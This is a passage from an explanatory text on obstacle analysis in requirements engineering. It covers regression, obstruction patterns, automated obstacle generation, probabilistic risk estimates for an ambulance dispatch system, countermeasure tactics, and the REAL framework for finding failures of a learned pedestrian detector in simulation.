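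Completeness therefore depends on what the engineers know, or think they know, about the domain. Van Lamsweerde's 2012 slides list broken wheels, which the 2000 paper does not mention, as an obstacle to the same assumption. A broken wheel is not necessarily blocked. An engineer who accepted the fourth property in 2000 could have validly proved that the three obstacles were complete, but the proof would have rested on a false statement about planes.

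### Splitting a negated goal

Engineers can often take the first steps down the tree by logic alone. They write down the negation of the goal and replace it with an equivalent statement that names separate cases:

- ¬(A ∧ B) means that at least one of the two is false.
- ¬(A → B) means that A is true but B is false.
- ¬(A ↔ B) means that one of the two is true without the other.

Van Lamsweerde applies the third rule to the automatic handbrake, which the car should release exactly when the driver wants to start. The designers connect the driver's wish to the brake through the accelerator pedal and the engine. This gives three subgoals, each of the form A ↔ B, and each can fail in two ways:

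| Subgoal | A without B | B without A |
|---|---|---|
| The brake releases ↔ the engine speeds up | The brake releases, but the engine has not sped up | The engine speeds up, but the brake stays on |
| The engine speeds up ↔ the driver presses the pedal | The engine speeds up, but nobody is pressing the pedal | The driver presses the pedal, but the engine does not speed up |
| The driver presses the pedal ↔ the driver wants to start | The driver presses the pedal without wanting to start | The driver wants to start but does not press the pedal |

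If the brake does something other than what the driver wants, at least one of these six things has happened. Engineers can derive this complete list without knowing anything about cars.

They need to know about cars to find the causes. No rule of logic could have told them about the air conditioning, for example. Van Lamsweerde's slides link this case to a driver "killed by his luxurious car on a hot summerday". The logic gave them the precise question of what else can make the engine speed up.

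### Working backwards through domain properties

The second technique, regression, uses domain knowledge at every step. The engineer looks for a domain property of the form "T is true only if N is true". If N is false, then T is false, so the engineer can replace "T is false" in the negated goal with "N is false". This gives a more specific obstacle, and the engineer can then repeat the step.

Van Lamsweerde's example starts from the goal that once an ambulance is on the scene, the crew resolves the incident:

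1. **State the goal.** OnScene ⇒ ◊Resolved. Whenever an ambulance is on the scene, the incident is resolved then or later.
2. **Negate it.** ◊(OnScene ∧ □¬Resolved). At some moment an ambulance is on the scene, and from then on the incident is never resolved.
3. **Ask what a resolved incident requires.** One necessary condition is that any injured person who needs critical care has received it. Replacing "not resolved" with the failure of this condition gives ◊(OnScene ∧ □(Injured ∧ NeedsCare ∧ ¬CareGiven)). An ambulance is on the scene, but an injured person needs care and never gets it.
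4. **Ask what giving care requires.** A crew on the scene can give the care only if the necessary resource, such as oxygen, is available in the ambulance. A second replacement gives ◊□(OnScene ∧ Injured ∧ NeedsCare ∧ ¬ResourceAvailable). From some moment on, an ambulance is on the scene with an injured person who needs care, but the resource is not available.

Two replacements have turned "the incident is not resolved" into "the ambulance lacks a resource", which a manager can investigate by checking what the ambulances carry. Van Lamsweerde omits the □ in the last formula, but it is needed because the obstacle would otherwise include cases in which a second crew soon brings the missing resource and the goal is still met.

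Each necessary condition adds a new branch of obstacles. Resolving an incident also requires that the injured person is admitted to hospital, so one obstacle is a hospital without a free bed. Checking for completeness can add further branches. In their version of the example, van Lamsweerde and Letier noticed that a patient can go without care even when the ambulance has the necessary resource. The crew may not use it on the patient, perhaps because the dispatching software gave them the wrong information or because the equipment is out of order.

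The wording of the goal affects what regression can find. The goal above has no deadline, so a crew that resolves the incident six hours late still meets it, and delay does not count as an obstacle. Other goals in the same model include a deadline, written as a subscript. For example, IncidentReported ⇒ ◊≤14 min OnScene requires an ambulance to be on the scene within 14 minutes of a report. Its negation covers ambulances that arrive late as well as those that never arrive.

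Engineers also have to decide when to stop looking for underlying causes. For the device that tracks the ambulances, Van Lamsweerde and Letier stopped after one step, at the obstacle "the device reports a wrong location". They lacked the technical details to go further, but they could plan for a wrong location without knowing why the device reported it.

### Reusing patterns

Many of these derivations have the same structure, so van Lamsweerde and Letier collected the common ones in a catalogue of obstruction patterns. They proved each pattern correct once, using a program that checks proofs in temporal logic. An engineer can then match a goal to a pattern, substitute the goal's specifics and get the obstacle without doing the derivation.

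The simplest pattern is a single step of regression. If the goal is C ⇒ T and the domain property is T ⇒ N, then ◊(C ∧ ¬N) is an obstacle. In the train example, C is the stop signal, T is the train stopping and N is the driver being responsive.

Other patterns describe failures that are harder to think of. The starvation pattern applies when the goal is C ⇒ ◊T and T requires some condition P. Its obstacle is

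◊(C ∧ □(¬T U ¬P))

Suppose C means that a user requests a shared resource, T means that the user gets it, and P means that nobody else has it. The formula then describes a user who requests the resource and keeps waiting while others repeatedly have it. In a library, for example, another reader could borrow the requested book each time a copy comes back, so the reader who requested it never gets it, even though every loan follows the rules.

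A different pattern concerns conditions that must persist. For a crew to reach an incident within 11 minutes, the crew must stay assigned to that incident and the ambulance must keep getting closer to it throughout the journey. The pattern therefore gives two obstacles: someone cancels or changes the assignment on the way, or the ambulance stops or drives in the wrong direction. Van Lamsweerde and Letier then list causes of the second obstacle, such as a breakdown, heavy traffic or a diversion.

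Engineers who do not want to use formulas can apply rules of thumb based on the same patterns. If an agent needs information to meet its goal, they consider whether the information could be missing, late, out of date, wrong or confused by the agent with something else, such as a value in different units. If the agent needs a resource, they consider whether it could be unavailable, broken or the wrong one. Van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that these rules are easier to use but much less accurate, and do not guarantee correct or complete results.

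To try out the techniques, they analysed the London ambulance service's computer dispatch system, which had two major failures in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals from the inquiry report, derived obstacles using a mixture of regression, patterns and rules of thumb, and compared these with what had gone wrong. The obstacles covered the problems that had occurred and many others that could have but did not. One obstacle was that a crew takes a mobilisation order meant for another ambulance. Many of the reported failures arose because the system handled this case badly.

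The comparison shows that the techniques can express real failures, but it is weak evidence that they would have predicted them. Van Lamsweerde and Letier took some of the goals from a report about the failures, so they knew which parts of the system deserved attention. In another comparison, on a meeting scheduler, the formal techniques produced all 17 obstacles that Potts had found informally and about a dozen more. This suggests that they find more than informal thinking does, although the known obstacles were again available in advance.

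### Alternating model checking and learning

Regression is laborious by hand, and the 2000 paper offered no software for it. Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues (2012), in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, automated much of the search for obstacles by combining two existing kinds of program, a model checker and an inductive learner. A model checker looks for a violation of a given statement in all the behaviour that a description allows. An inductive learner infers general rules from examples, and this one, unlike a neural network, produces logical rules that a person can read.

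Van Lamsweerde illustrates the method with the goal Allocated ⇒ ○MobilisedByPhone: when the system allocates an ambulance to an incident, the crew is mobilised by phone at the next moment. Two domain properties state that this can happen only if the crew responds and the ambulance is ready. The method then works as follows:

1. **Build a model.** A program uses the domain properties to construct a diagram of states and events that contains every sequence of events they allow.
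2. **Find a failure.** The model checker looks for a sequence that violates the goal. It finds one in which the system allocates an ambulance and the crew ignores the call.
3. **Find a success.** The model checker also looks for a sequence in which the system allocates an ambulance and the crew is mobilised. Sequences without any allocation would be useless here, because they meet the goal trivially.
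4. **Learn the difference.** The learner looks for a general condition that is true in the failure and false in the success. It proposes ◊(Allocated ∧ ¬CrewResponsive): at some moment the system has allocated an ambulance but the crew does not respond.
5. **Choose and repeat.** If there are several proposals, an engineer selects those that seem likely and severe, and can add domain properties. The program then assumes that the selected obstacles do not occur and starts again.

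The second round excludes the unresponsive crew and finds a different failure, in which the ambulance is not ready. If the engineer adds that a crew can respond only if its phone is working, the method also finds the more specific obstacle that the phone does not work. The method ends when the model checker finds no more violations of the goal.

The engineer no longer has to invent examples or check separately that each obstacle can occur, because every obstacle comes from a sequence that the domain properties allow. But people still have to write the goals and domain properties in formal language and decide which obstacles matter.

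Alrajeh and colleagues tested the method on the London ambulance specification. It generated all the obstacles that van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived by hand and some new ones, including one in which an ambulance loses its allocation on the way. The inquiry had reported that crews failed to reach incidents because of incorrect allocations. Some results were too general. In the train example, the learner could propose an unresponsive driver as an obstacle even when the signal was not at stop, although further experiments suggested that more examples of success would help. Because the test reused an existing specification, it shows that the program can match and extend work done by hand, but not how well it would do on a system nobody had analysed.

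### What the domain description leaves out

With all four techniques, analysts can find only obstacles that their description of the domain can express. If the description does not mention phones, for example, neither regression nor a model checker will identify a broken phone as an obstacle.

The train example shows that a domain-complete set of obstacles can still leave one out. Alrajeh and colleagues gave their program two necessary conditions for the train to stop, a responsive driver and a visible signal. They report that the program found the two corresponding obstacles and that this set is domain-complete. But van Lamsweerde's obstacle tree for the same goal includes a third, brake failure. The program had no information about brakes, so its set is complete only if a responsive driver and a visible signal are enough to stop a train.

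Van Lamsweerde and Letier reply that the description does not have to be rich at the start, because the analysis helps to extend it. At each step the engineer asks an expert what must be true for the desired condition to hold. Asking "what could go wrong with the train?" tends to produce a few familiar answers, whereas asking "what does a train need in order to stop?" should lead a railway engineer to mention the brakes. Each answer provides a new domain property and hence a new obstacle.

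The automated method can also expose gaps in the domain description. In the London ambulance test, the model checker produced a sequence in which an incident was resolved before any ambulance had been mobilised. Nothing in the description ruled out this absurd sequence, so the engineers could see that a domain property was missing or too weak.

The reply is convincing where experts know the necessary conditions but haven't written them down, as with brakes, phones and hospital beds, and weaker where nobody knows them. For example, an engineer could have asked what must be true for the Honda CR-V to detect a pedestrian at night, but no expert could have answered from a written rule. The institute that tested the car still does not know why reflective strips caused trouble.

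## Estimating obstacles and choosing countermeasures

A thorough search for obstacles usually finds more than a project has the resources to counter, so engineers have to work out which ones matter most. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Goal-Oriented Risk Analysis*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde present a way to calculate this. Engineers estimate a probability for each obstacle at the bottom of the obstacle trees, then combine these probabilities up through the trees and the goal model to estimate how often the system will meet its top goal.

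### Required and estimated satisfaction

Some goals come with a tolerance. The ORCON standard for ambulance services asks for an ambulance on the scene within 14 minutes in at least 95% of cases. That 95% is the goal's required degree of satisfaction, or RDS(G). The estimated degree of satisfaction, P(G), is the probability that the system meets the goal, given the obstacles that may occur. The severity of the violation is the difference between the two:

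SV(G) = RDS(G) − P(G)

If the result is positive, the system falls short. A goal that must never fail has an RDS of 1.

Van Lamsweerde counts only the cases in which a goal applies. A night with no reported incidents does not break the ambulance service's goal of arriving within 14 minutes, but it is no evidence that the service can meet that goal. For the braking system, counting miles of empty motorway would push the estimate towards 100%.

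"Severity" here measures how often the goal fails, not how much harm follows, so it is narrower than in ordinary risk analysis. An ambulance that arrives a minute late and one that never arrives each count as one failure. Engineers who want to distinguish the two have to write separate goals, such as a stricter one for cardiac arrests. Cailliau's doctoral thesis, *Software Requirements Engineering* (2018), develops the method further and suggests combining several top goals in a weighted sum that reflects their priorities.

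The thesis also tightens the probabilistic definition of an obstacle, under which even the day being Tuesday could count. Cailliau requires

P(¬G | O, Dom) > P(¬G | Dom)

The goal must be more likely to fail when O occurs than in general. Under this condition, its being Tuesday counts as an obstacle only if ambulances are late more often on Tuesdays.

### The ambulance calculation

Suppose an obstacle O has two sub-obstacles, O₁ and O₂. If O needs both of them (an AND-refinement), its probability is

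P(O) = P(O₁) × P(O₂) × P(O | O₁, O₂)

The last factor is the probability that O follows when both have occurred. If either can cause O (an OR-refinement), engineers first calculate the probability that neither does, and subtract it from 1:

P(O) = 1 − [1 − P(O₁) × P(O | O₁)] × [1 − P(O₂) × P(O | O₂)]

Once they reach the top of the tree, they convert the obstacle's probability into the satisfaction of the goal it obstructs:

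P(G) = 1 − P(O) × P(¬G | O)

From there they work up the goal model. They multiply the probabilities of two subgoals if a goal needs both, and weight each subgoal's probability by how often its case arises if the subgoals cover different cases.

Van Lamsweerde's ambulance example uses all of these rules. The input figures are invented for illustration:

1. **The crew gets lost.** An ambulance goes to an unfamiliar area on 20% of journeys, and its satellite navigation fails on 10%. When both happen, the crew gets lost 95% of the time. This gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019.
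2. **The ambulance is late.** Traffic jams trap 2% of ambulances and 0.5% break down. Of the lost ambulances 99% miss the deadline, as do 98% of those in traffic jams and all that break down. This gives 1 − (1 − 0.019 × 0.99) × (1 − 0.02 × 0.98) × (1 − 0.005 × 1) = 0.0429.
3. **The ambulance arrives in time.** Lateness always violates this goal, so its probability is 1 − 0.0429 = 0.957.
4. **A crew at its station receives the order.** The fax gets through with a probability of 0.90 and the phone call with 0.95, and either is enough. This gives 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.995.
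5. **Any allocated crew receives the order.** Crews are at their station in 60% of cases. On the road, the order gets through with a probability of 0.98. This gives 0.60 × 0.995 + 0.40 × 0.98 = 0.989.
6. **An ambulance reaches the incident in time.** The software allocates an ambulance with a probability of 0.98. The top goal therefore reaches 0.98 × 0.989 × 0.957 = 0.928.

The standard requires 0.95, so the system falls short by 0.022. It misses the target because it loses a few per cent at each of three stages.

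### Which obstacles to resolve first

Engineers rank the obstacles by repeating the calculation with some of them removed. The table shows the results for the three causes of lateness, with the losses in allocating ambulances and sending orders unchanged.

| Obstacles that can occur | Top goal met | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 96.9% | None |
| Breakdown | 96.4% | None |
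| Getting lost | 95.1% | None |
| Traffic jam | 95.0% | None |
| Getting lost and breakdown | 94.6% | 0.4 |
| Traffic jam and breakdown | 94.5% | 0.5 |
| Getting lost and traffic jam | 93.2% | 1.8 |
| All three | 92.8% | 2.2 |

None of these obstacles alone takes the goal below 95%, but any two together do, so an engineer who checked them one at a time would find no problem. Getting lost and traffic jams cause the largest shortfall of any pair, so van Lamsweerde resolves these first. Resolving only one of them would not be enough, because if crews never got lost, traffic jams and breakdowns would still limit the service to 94.5%.

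The most frequent obstacle is not the most damaging. Ambulances go to unfamiliar areas ten times as often as they get stuck in traffic, but an unfamiliar area causes little harm unless the navigation also fails.

With n obstacles there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a complete search soon becomes impractical. Cailliau recommends starting with single obstacles, resolving the critical ones and then moving on to pairs. The thesis applies this to a cooling system for a pool of spent nuclear fuel. Of 91 pairs of obstacles, 39 took the main goal below its target, but 36 of these contained an obstacle that did so alone, leaving only three that checking single obstacles would have missed.

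### Obstacles with a common cause

The formulas multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the obstacles are independent, meaning that each is equally likely whether or not the other occurs. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors and each fails in 10% of encounters. If the failures are independent, both detectors fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of encounters. If fog causes most of the failures, however, the second detector might fail in 80% of the encounters where the first fails. Both then fail in 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of encounters, eight times as many. The second detector works in only 20% of the encounters where the first fails, rather than the 90% expected if the failures were independent.

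In an OR-refinement, by contrast, assuming independence overestimates the probability of the obstacle. The probability that at least one of the two detectors fails is 0.19 if they are independent and 0.12 with the common cause. Engineers who overlook a common cause therefore underrate a system that needs both parts to work and, more dangerously, overrate one that relies on a backup.

Step 4 of the ambulance calculation contains a backup of this kind. Suppose whatever stops the phone call, perhaps a damaged line, always stops the fax as well. The order then reaches a crew at its station with probability 0.95 instead of 0.995, and the top goal falls to 90.2%. The shortfall more than doubles, to 4.8 points, although the separate failure rates of the fax and the phone have not changed.

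Van Lamsweerde's remedy is to replace two dependent obstacles with three: only the first occurs, only the second occurs, or both occur. For the detectors in fog, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08. These cases are mutually exclusive, so engineers can add their probabilities without approximation, but someone still has to estimate the 0.08 probability that both occur.

Cailliau deals with a related error, which is counting the same obstacle more than once when it appears in several places. In the cooling system, a pump and a valve both need electricity, which is unavailable in 4% of cases. Working upwards step by step gives each a 0.96 probability of working and their parent goal a probability of 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92, which counts the power failure twice. Cailliau instead lists every combination of bottom-level obstacles that defeats the parent goal. The power failure appears in that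 list once, so the result is 0.96. This works only if the common cause is in the model. If one tree contains "camera misses pedestrian" and another "radar misses pedestrian", the program treats them as independent until someone adds fog to both as a common cause.

### Where the probabilities come from

Engineers can use repair records to estimate how likely a satellite navigation device is to fail. Cailliau also lists measurements and suppliers' specifications as sources, but notes that for many obstacles such data do not exist or cost too much, so engineers have to ask experts.

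The method's estimates can be rough. Fahmideh, Beydoun and Low (2020), in *Experiential probabilistic assessment of cloud services*, apply it to moving a company's data to Amazon's cloud storage. In their example, one of ten large uploads measured over a week took more than a day, and they put the probability of a slow upload at 0.2. With so few uploads, the true rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to over 40%. They put the probability of a power failure at Amazon's data centre at 0.001, and the only reason they give is that such a failure is unlikely.

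Engineers can test how well experts estimate by asking them about quantities whose values are already known. In an example by Cailliau, a temperature sensor has a failure rate of 4.37%. One expert is 80% confident that the rate lies between 2.31% and 2.88%, and another that it lies between 4.18% and 5.22%. Both ranges are narrow, but only the second contains the correct value. After several such questions, engineers can give more weight to the experts who do well.

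Experts can also give a range for the probability of each obstacle. A program then draws a value from each range, calculates the satisfaction of the top goal, and repeats this many times. The engineers learn in what share of the draws the system misses its target. This reflects the uncertainty in the experts' estimates, which a single figure based on guesses would not show.

None of this solves the problem of a learned component in new situations. A past failure rate is an average over the situations in which someone recorded it. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 30% in fog. Where 1% of encounters happen in fog, it misses

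0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.013

or 1.3% of pedestrians. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a region where 20% of encounters happen in fog, the rate becomes

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.068

The detector has not changed, but it now misses five times as many people. Engineers who used the old rate as a leaf probability would badly underestimate the risk.

Dividing the obstacle further makes it easier to estimate. Weather records can show how often fog occurs in the new region, and tests can show how often the detector fails in fog. But this works only for conditions that someone has listed, because there is no frequency to look up for a situation nobody has thought of. Even an expert who is good at judging sensor failures may have no idea how a trained model will respond to such a situation.

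Frequencies can also change from past levels because people adapt to the system. If crews rely on satellite navigation, they may learn fewer streets and so be unfamiliar with more of the city.

When no good estimate exists, engineers can work backwards from the target. In the ambulance example, if crews never got lost, the service would meet its target as long as traffic jams trapped no more than about 1.5% of ambulances. The engineers then only have to judge whether the true figure is above or below 1.5%. For a learned component, they can use the same calculation to find how low its failure rate has to be, then ask whether any feasible test could establish a rate that low.

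### Eight ways to counter an obstacle

Once they know which obstacles are critical, engineers look for changes to the goals, the responsibilities or the environment. Van Lamsweerde describes eight tactics:

| Tactic | What the engineers do | Ambulance example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | Find another way to meet the parent goal | The software allocates only ambulances from the incident's own district, so that crews know the area |
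| Agent substitution | Make a different agent responsible | Crews allocate ambulances instead of the software, which sometimes picks one that is not ready |
| Obstacle prevention | Add a goal that the obstacle must not occur | No ambulance may set off without an order of its own |
| Goal weakening | Relax the goal so that the obstacle no longer violates it | Only ambulances that have not broken down have to arrive in time |
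| Obstacle reduction | Make the obstacle less likely | Managers reward crews for avoiding practices that cause it |
| Goal restoration | Let the obstacle occur, then meet the goal anyway | If an ambulance gets lost, the dispatcher sends another that is nearer to the scene |
| Obstacle mitigation | Let the obstacle occur, but limit its consequences | If the wrong crew takes an order, the dispatcher finds out which ambulance has gone |
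| Domain transformation | Change the environment so that the obstacle cannot occur or does no damage | Orders at the station omit the address, which appears only on a terminal inside the allocated ambulance |

Three of these examples concern the same obstacle, a crew that takes an order meant for another ambulance. A rule against this is easy to introduce, but it is an expectation on people, who may ignore it in an emergency. Removing the address from the printed order is more reliable, because the wrong crew would not know where to go, but every ambulance then needs a working terminal. Telling the dispatcher which ambulance has gone does not prevent the mix-up, but it keeps the software's records correct.

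Every countermeasure is a new goal and can have obstacles of its own. For example, the dispatcher can replace a lost ambulance only if someone notices that it is lost, and all the ambulances in an incident's district may be busy while one just across the boundary is free. Engineers therefore have to analyse countermeasures too. To decide when this is worth the effort, Cailliau suggests calculating the top goal once as if the countermeasure always worked and once as if it never did.

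In the cooling example, a backup pump that always worked would raise satisfaction of the top goal from 81.74% to 94.94%. Because this potential gain is about 13 points, the pump's obstacles are worth searching for carefully. Agent substitution, in which software instead of a human operator requests extra water after an alarm, raises satisfaction only to 81.77%. The main obstacles to supplying that water, such as failures of the pump itself, are the same whoever makes the request.

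### Choosing by cost

Engineers rarely have the money for every countermeasure. Cailliau's procedure first finds the lowest cost at which the top goal reaches its required level, and then the selection at that cost that raises the top goal the most. The cooling example has six possible countermeasures and therefore 64 possible selections, of which 24 bring the top goal to the required 95%. If every countermeasure costs the same, the cheapest of these 24 contain two countermeasures. The best pair is repairing the cooling system and providing backup power, which brings the top goal to 97.18%.

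Assuming equal costs is a simplification, since a second pump and a new line of code rarely cost the same. The result also depends on the leaf probabilities, so engineers should check whether the same selection is still best when they vary the uncertain ones. Trying every selection is easy with six countermeasures, but each additional countermeasure doubles the number of selections.

### How weakening a goal can hide a risk

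Weakening a goal is one of the most frequently used tactics, and it is often reasonable, since nobody can expect an ambulance with a broken engine to arrive within 11 minutes. But if engineers exclude breakdowns from the goal and do nothing else, the calculated satisfaction of the top goal rises from 92.8% to 93.2% even though no ambulance arrives sooner.

The completeness check for goal refinements can expose this. The top goal still covers every reported incident, but its subgoals no longer cover incidents in which the ambulance breaks down, so they do not entail the top goal. Engineers can repair the refinement by adding a goal for the missing case, such as that the dispatcher sends a second ambulance whenever one breaks down. Cailliau makes this repair part of the method, with one subgoal covering the cases in which the obstacle does not occur and the countermeasure covering the rest.

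They can also repair it by weakening the top goal in the same way. The model is then complete again, and every proof about it is valid, but patients whose ambulance broke down no longer count as failures. Checking the logic cannot reveal this mistake, so someone has to compare the new top goal with what people originally asked for, an ambulance within 14 minutes in 95% of all cases.

The exception can be hard to notice in a system with learned components. For example, "the car brakes for every pedestrian" may become "the car brakes for every pedestrian that the detector reports". The second goal may be a sensible requirement for the braking controller, but as a goal for the whole car it excludes the pedestrians the detector misses. Bennaceur and colleagues define "visible" as perceptible by the system, which carries the same danger if nobody checks how often the system fails to perceive a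 pedestrian.

### Revising goals by learning

*Risk-Driven Revision of Requirements Models* (Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues, 2016) automates two of the eight tactics, weakening and substitution. It extends the earlier combination of a model checker and a learner, which found obstacles but did not resolve them.

The model checker again produces sequences of events, called traces, some with the obstacle and some without. The learner then searches for revisions that make the obstructed goal true in all of these traces. It must also keep the goals consistent, so if it changes a condition that a subgoal shares with its parent, it must change the parent too. It selects the working revisions with the fewest additions and deletions. If several are equally small, the engineer gets them all as alternatives.

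One test uses the automatic handbrake that the air conditioning can release by mistake. The engineers add an electronic handbrake, with a button and a controller, to the description of the domain. In the first round, the program replaces the accelerator with the button in six goals. In the second, it replaces the engine speed with the controller, so releasing the brake no longer depends on the engine. Although people had to come up with the button, the program determined how to use it consistently throughout the model.

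In a second test, on the London ambulance model, the obstacle is a breakdown. The program proposes three weaker goals, each of which requires an ambulance to reach the incident and intervene in time:

- if the ambulance is on its way and is not broken down;
- if the ambulance is on its way and never breaks down;
- if the ambulance is on its way and does not break down before it intervenes.

Alrajeh and colleagues prefer the first version. They reject the second, which no agent could carry out, presumably because nobody can know in advance that an ambulance will never break down. They also reject the third, although it sounds the most sensible in English, because it overlooks cases where the ambulance never intervenes. In the formula, "before it intervenes" implies that the ambulance does intervene at some point, so if it never does, the condition is false and the goal counts as met.

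The first version also shows how much the result depends on the traces. In the printed trace, the ambulance breaks down as it sets off. An ambulance that breaks down halfway would still violate the revised goal, so the program would need another trace and another round. The proofs guarantee that the revised goals hold in the traces supplied. They guarantee this in general only if those traces represent everything that can happen in the domain, and nobody can supply such a set for a learned component.

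### Handling obstacles while the system runs

Engineers can also leave some decisions until the system is in use. They prepare several countermeasures, and a program monitors how often the obstacles occur and switches between countermeasures when necessary. Van Lamsweerde recommends this for obstacles that are tolerable at first but may become too frequent.

Cailliau demonstrates the approach on a simulated flood-warning system, which can measure a river's speed with either an ultrasound sensor or a camera. The program checks the system at regular intervals and counts how often each obstacle occurs. It replaces the experts' estimates in the formulas with these frequencies and recalculates the probability of meeting the top goal, which is that residents receive a warning. In one run, the ultrasound sensor began to fail more often, this probability fell below the required level at 08:26, and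 the program switched to the camera. By 09:21 the camera's images had become too noisy, and the program switched back.

Monitoring corrects bad estimates, but it takes time. To measure an obstacle's probability p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the program needs about

n = (1.96 / m)² × p × (1 − p)

observations. For a probability of about 20% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 6,146, or an hour and 42 minutes at one observation per second. In practice it may take much longer, because the formula assumes independent observations and a sensor that is faulty now will probably still be faulty a second later.

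If the program keeps all its old data, it reacts slowly when conditions change. Cailliau therefore lets it keep only recent data, for example the last 100 observations. But with 100 observations the margin of error grows to about eight percentage points, so the program may switch countermeasures because of chance fluctuations.

This approach suits frequent obstacles with mild consequences. If an obstacle occurs once in a million journeys and kills someone, engineers cannot wait for the program to count enough cases. The program must also be able to observe the obstacle. A flood-warning system can often recognise a broken sensor because the readings stop. But when a detector misses a pedestrian, its output is the same as for an empty road, so a program that watches only that output cannot count the misses. Engineers have to monitor a related condition instead, such as fog, or find the missed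 pedestrians later by comparing the detector's output with another record of the same journey.

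## Obstacle analysis applied to learned components

A simulator stores the position of each pedestrian it draws, so engineers always have a second record of the journey. They can simulate many crossings, pick out the ones that end in a collision and look for what these have in common. For a learned component, this is often the only way to find specific obstacles.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier's older technique works backwards from a goal through the conditions it needs, but it cannot continue through a trained model, which has no written rules for an engineer to read. A hand-written detector might count a figure as a pedestrian only if it is at least 40 pixels tall. An engineer could tell from that rule that a pedestrian who appears smaller is an obstacle.

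With a learned component, engineers reason from failures to the conditions behind them. The program that Alrajeh and colleagues built in 2012 also learned obstacles by comparing failed and successful sequences of events, but it took the sequences from a written description of the domain. For a learned component, the sequences come from running the component itself, and any obstacle that engineers infer from them is a generalisation that further runs could overturn. For example, if every simulated child in the failed runs wore a dark coat, engineers might infer that the coat was the obstacle.

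### How REAL turns failures into obstacles

Bennaceur and colleagues built REAL ("Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail"), a framework around this kind of inference. They take the concept of an obstacle from van Lamsweerde and Letier's 2000 paper and from *Obstacle Analysis in Requirements Engineering* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2025), a retrospective on the method and its emerging challenges.

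REAL starts with a grammar, a set of rules that defines which scenarios the search may produce. The top rule is short:

⟨scenario⟩ ::= ⟨actor⟩ ⟨environment⟩ ⟨behaviour⟩

Every scenario consists of an actor, an environment and a behaviour. Further rules list the options for each part, such as a child for the actor, 50% fog for the environment and crossing from left to right for the behaviour. Writing these rules takes the same knowledge as writing domain properties, and engineers extend the grammar whenever they learn of something new from a failure or a stakeholder.

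An evolutionary algorithm then produces the scenarios. It starts with a random set, runs each scenario in the simulator and scores the result, giving higher scores to collisions, late braking and unnecessary braking. It then combines and alters the high-scoring scenarios to make the next set, and repeats the process. Because the search favors scenarios in which the car fails, the share that end in a collision doesn't show how often the car would hit someone in real use. Engineers still need a sample that matches real traffic to estimate a probability for an obstacle tree.

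Each run leaves a trace, a record of what the car and the pedestrian did. If D(θ) stands for the domain in one particular situation θ, a failure is a situation in which

D(θ), S ⊭ R

Not every failure should lead to a change in the requirements, so REAL passes on only those that occur in admissible situations, which are physically plausible and within the safety bounds and operating conditions that the engineers have set. Bennaceur and colleagues call these failures valid and the rest spurious. They count a collision in 50% fog as valid, because a car could plausibly encounter such fog, and treat extreme fog as outside the intended domain. Spurious failures can still be informative, because repeated collisions in extreme fog show that nobody has yet specified where the domain ends.

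This filter excludes both impossible cases and possible ones. Excluding an impossible case, such as a pedestrian four metres tall, resembles the consistency condition in van Lamsweerde and Letier's definition, which excludes only events that contradict the domain properties. A car may drive into extreme fog, but engineers exclude it because they have decided that the system is not for such weather. Bennaceur and colleagues give no figure for the density at which plausible fog becomes extreme.

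The next step is to group the valid failures and give each group a condition that explains it. In REAL, a condition O is an obstacle if

D(θ), S ⊨ O and O ⇒ ¬R

In REAL, the situation and the system S together produce a condition O, and the requirement fails whenever O holds. Under the older definition, whether a condition obstructs a goal depends only on the domain properties. In REAL, it also depends on S, which includes the trained model. A child at the kerb may therefore be an obstacle for one version of the detector but not for the next, and retraining can remove some obstacles while creating others. A list of obstacles is valid only for the model that the engineers tested, so they need to repeat the search after every retraining and include scenarios that the previous version passed.

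Grouping is useful because two collisions that look alike can violate different parts of the satisfaction argument. Bennaceur and colleagues separate the obstacles "adverse weather" and "pedestrian size too small". In dense fog, the visibility assumption in D is false. A child in clear weather is visible to any driver, so a detector that misses the child has not met its specification. More training images might help the detector recognize the child, but they cannot help it detect a person whom fog has completely hidden.

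The grammar limits the search much as a domain description limits regression. A grammar that includes only bright and dark clothing would never have produced the reflective strips that defeated the Honda CR-V. Even if it had included them, the simulator would have had to reproduce how they look in headlights. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim completeness, and they list a pedestrian who falls, a dog that enters the road and an encounter between a pedestrian and a cyclist as cases their experiments did not cover.

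### The braking experiments

The framework was demonstrated on the automated braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The detector was YOLOv5s, the smaller of two versions of a widely used object detector, and it was trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each experiment varied a few features of the crossing and held the rest constant.

| Experiment | What varied | Runs | Result |
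|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Adult or child, clothing, direction, place | 25 | Unreliable detection of adults and children |
| Size | Adult or child | Not stated | Children consistently missed, adults detected fairly reliably |
| Distance and direction | Near or far, from left or right, adult or child | 15 per combination, 120 in all | Failures at short distance |
| Clothing | Brightness and contrast, adult or child | 15 with adults, 15 with children | Adults mostly detected, but late braking in at least one case of bright clothing; children unreliable |
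| Fog | Adult or child, in 50% fog | 5 with adults, 5 with children | Children consistently missed, adults sometimes detected late |

Bennaceur and colleagues sorted the failures by hand into three groups: size (children), poor contrast with the surroundings, and fog. The evidence for size is the most convincing, since children were a problem in every experiment with separate results for them. The evidence for contrast is weaker because no experiment varied the background on its own. This group includes a failure to stop for an adult at short distance, which they attribute to a cluttered background. The fog result rests on only five runs. Even if the detector missed the child in all five, its true miss rate in such fog could be as low as 55%, by the same 5% convention used for the bounds on clean test runs.

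### Countermeasures at four levels

REAL sorts countermeasures by what the engineers change: the data, the model, the system around the model, or the requirements and domain assumptions. The first three change S and leave R unchanged. Bennaceur and colleagues tried at least one countermeasure of each type.

Replacing the detector with YOLOv5m, the larger version, raised the mean average precision from 0.47 to 0.55. This score, between 0 and 1, reflects how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how closely it locates the objects. The larger model also took longer to process each image, 7.22 milliseconds instead of 5.62, and the car still braked too late at short distances.

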